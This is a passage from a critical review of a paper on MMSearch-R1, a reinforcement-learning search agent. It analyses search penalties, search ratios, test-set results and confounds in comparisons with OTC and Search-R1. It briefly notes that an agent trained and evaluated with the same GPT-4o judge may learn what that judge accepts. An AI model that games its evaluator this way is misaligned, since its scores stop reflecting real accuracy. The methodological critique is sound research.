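Wu and colleagues also controlled the mix of training questions. They trained a first model on 13,200 questions, had it attempt each one eight times, and discarded the questions it always got wrong. They labelled a question search-free if any attempt succeeded without a search, and search-required if only attempts with searches succeeded. The final training set had about 3,400 search-required questions and 1,600 search-free ones.

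These labels are less reliable than closed-book ones because the first model chose whether to search. If it searched in all eight attempts, the question counted as search-required even if the model could have answered without searching. One lucky guess was also enough to label a question search-free.

The 10% penalty and the balanced training questions both seem to have been necessary to limit searching. When Wu and colleagues removed either one, the agent soon used nearly 100% of its allowed searches.

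Both runs had slightly higher training rewards than the full method, but the rewards are not comparable. Without the penalty, a correct answer after a search earns 1.00 instead of 0.91, so the reward can rise with no change in accuracy. The run without balancing used different questions. Wu and colleagues don't report either agent's accuracy on the test sets, so readers can't judge how the penalty affected accuracy.

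### Did MMSearch-R1 search less?

In the main comparison, the trained agent reached 54.6% accuracy with a search ratio of 67.1%, while the untrained model, which had to search twice per question, reached 51.6% with a ratio of 100%. The search ratio is the share of the two allowed searches that the agent used, so 67.1% means 1.34 searches per question. One passage in the paper instead defines it as the share of questions on which the agent searched. Only the first definition fits the results on FVQA-test, the test set that the group built, where the agent averaged 0.73 image searches and 0.60 text searches per question, a total of 1.33.

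With ratios converted to searches per question, the averages over five test sets are:

| 7B model | Searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, search disabled | 0 | 21.9% |
| Untrained, free to choose | 1.04 | 43.1% |
| Untrained, two compulsory searches | 2 | 51.6% |
| MMSearch-R1, free to choose | 1.34 | 54.6% |
| MMSearch-R1, two compulsory searches | 2 | about 58% |

Whether the agent learned to search less depends on the baseline. It made a third fewer searches than the fixed procedure, in which searching was mandatory. But the same model before training, given the same prompt and free to decide whether to search, averaged only 1.04 searches. Training therefore increased searching by about 30%, and accuracy rose by 11.5 points. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the untrained model often failed to search when it needed to, which they attribute to poor instruction following.

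The separate test sets give a clearer picture. Each cell gives accuracy, with searches per question in brackets where they vary:

| Test set | Untrained, no search | Untrained, free to choose | MMSearch-R1, free to choose | Untrained, two searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA (general facts) | 38.4% | 50.6% (0.76) | 57.4% (0.85) | 51.6% |
| FVQA-test (the group's own) | 20.3% | 46.4% (1.10) | 58.4% (1.34) | 52.9% |
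| InfoSeek (facts from Wikidata) | 20.1% | 43.8% (1.22) | 55.1% (1.23) | 53.7% |
| LiveVQA (news) | 17.8% | 34.2% (0.87) | 48.4% (1.52) | 48.0% |
| MMSearch (news and rare facts) | 12.8% | 40.4% (1.24) | 53.8% (1.77) | 52.2% |

On InfoSeek, the trained model was 11.3 points more accurate than the untrained one. The two made almost the same number of searches, so training improved something other than the amount of searching. It is less clear what improved, because the trained model may have been better at choosing which questions to search for, writing queries or reading the results.

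The trained agent also searched least on SimpleVQA, where the untrained model could answer the most questions without searching, and most on MMSearch, where it could answer the fewest. The largest increase was on LiveVQA, where the untrained model had searched too little. These differences between test sets are consistent with the agent having learned something about when to search, though they are only indirect evidence about individual questions.

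LiveVQA and MMSearch, the two sets with recent news, come closest to ruling out answers from memory. The trained agent led the untrained model, which was required to search twice, by only 0.4 points on LiveVQA and 1.6 on MMSearch, compared with 5.8 on SimpleVQA. MMSearch has 171 picture questions, so 1.6 points is about three questions. On recent material, the agent matched the fixed procedure with 12% to 24% fewer searches, a more modest result than the overall average suggests. Neither set rules out memory completely, since the untrained model answered 12.8% and 17.8% of the questions without searching.

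### The test with two compulsory searches

Wu and colleagues tested how well the model uses search separately from how it decides whether to search. They ran the untrained and trained models through the same fixed procedure, with one image search and one text search for every question. The trained model was 6.5 points more accurate on one group of test sets and 6.2 points more accurate on the other. They conclude that training taught the model to write better queries and to extract more from the results.

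The test supports the combined claim but can't separate its parts. The gain could come from how the trained model wrote the text query, read both sets of results or composed the answer. The image search involves no query writing, because the agent always submits the original picture. Query quality is also harder to measure in the text search, because a separate 32-billion-parameter model summarises each page. Its prompt includes the user's question, so it can pick out the right fact even when the query was vague. Swapping text queries between the two models compared in the test would show how much of the gain came from the queries.

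The test also doesn't show that the *penalty* improved anything, because Wu and colleagues don't test the agent trained without a penalty with the fixed procedure. That agent practised searching on nearly every question, so it might have learned to write better queries than MMSearch-R1.

Adding the gains to the untrained model's 51.6% gives the trained model about 58% under the fixed procedure, with its two compulsory searches, compared with 54.6% when it chose for itself whether to search. Some of the searches it skipped would therefore have helped, but each extra correct answer would have taken about 20 searches, which may not be worth it. The prompts differ between the two procedures, which may explain part of the gap.

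Even so, the agent chose which searches to skip much better than chance. If it had skipped searches on random questions, it would have needed a closed-book accuracy of about 48% to reach 54.6% with 1.34 searches. The untrained model's closed-book accuracy was 21.9%, and training is unlikely to have more than doubled it. Part of the agent's advantage over random skipping may come from dropping second searches, which usually add less than first ones.

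Wu and colleagues also report that the share of questions answered correctly without a search rose on InfoSeek and SimpleVQA, which they interpret as better use of internal knowledge. But the share would also rise if the model's knowledge stayed the same and it just stopped searching for facts it already knew. Running the trained model with search disabled would show which explanation is right.

### Seeds, penalty sizes and time saved

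Wu and colleagues tried seven penalty factors and found that large penalties suppress searching and reduce accuracy. Their results provide most of the graph needed for the last test, but they don't include a data point at zero penalty or repeated training runs at each penalty size.

Five repeats of the main evaluation gave a standard deviation of 0.3 points for average accuracy, so the three-point lead over the fixed procedure is much larger than the evaluation noise. However, the sources of variation the paper lists are sampling, the judge model and the search tools, which all affect testing, so the repeats don't show how much a second training run would differ. One run took about 230 GPU-hours, so testing five penalty sizes with three seeds each would take about 3,450 GPU-hours, not counting the machines that run the page summariser.

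The reduction in searches also overstates the practical saving. On FVQA-test, MMSearch-R1 made 33.5% fewer searches than the fixed procedure but took only 18.4% less time (16.2 seconds per question against 19.8). It used slightly more tokens in total because it wrote about 160 tokens per question, compared with 16 for the fixed procedure.

The same paper includes a model that searched less without searching better. Wu and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate 8,000 correct responses from GPT-4o. It averaged about 0.75 searches per question, little more than half as many as MMSearch-R1, and would have ranked first on search count alone, but it was less accurate on all five test sets.

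### Confounds in published comparisons

Published comparisons often lack a matched control, so an apparent reduction in searches can come from differences other than the reward, such as the prompt. OTC's prompt included an instruction to make every search count, while its baseline's did not.

The baseline itself can vary even more. Three groups report these figures for a 7B Search-R1 agent:

| Source of the baseline | Searches per question |
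|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, PPO | 3.68 |
| Sun and colleagues, the stronger of two agents | 2.36 |
| Tang and colleagues | 1.25 |

OTC's own 7B PPO agent made 1.47 searches, 60% fewer than the first baseline and 18% more than the last. The groups used different starting models, prompts or test sets, so the figures could all be correct. But a percentage reduction is hard to interpret without knowing how often the baseline searched and whether that was typical.

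Wang and colleagues claim up to 68.3% fewer tool calls and up to 215.4% higher tool productivity. Cutting calls by 68.3% with no change in accuracy would by itself raise productivity by 1/0.317 − 1, or about 215%, so the second figure adds almost no evidence to the first.

Changing how training scores the answer can matter as much as changing the penalty. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced exact match in the reward with GPT-4o's judgement. Average accuracy rose from 55.7% to 59.5%, and searches rose from 1.55 to 1.65 per question. The evaluation used the same judge and prompt, so part of the accuracy gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. The mix of training questions also matters, since both agents in this experiment trained on data with fewer questions that need no search than the main agent's data, and even the exact-match agent searched more than the main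 agent (1.55 against 1.34 searches per question).

A model can stop searching early for reasons unrelated to any search penalty. *DR-MMSearchAgent* describes "premature interaction collapse" in agents that search with images and text. It attributes the problem to rewards that arrive only at the end of a trajectory and to redundant material that fills the context. If a control trained without the penalty but with the same context limit also stops early, the penalty is not the main cause, and reducing it will not restore the missing searches.
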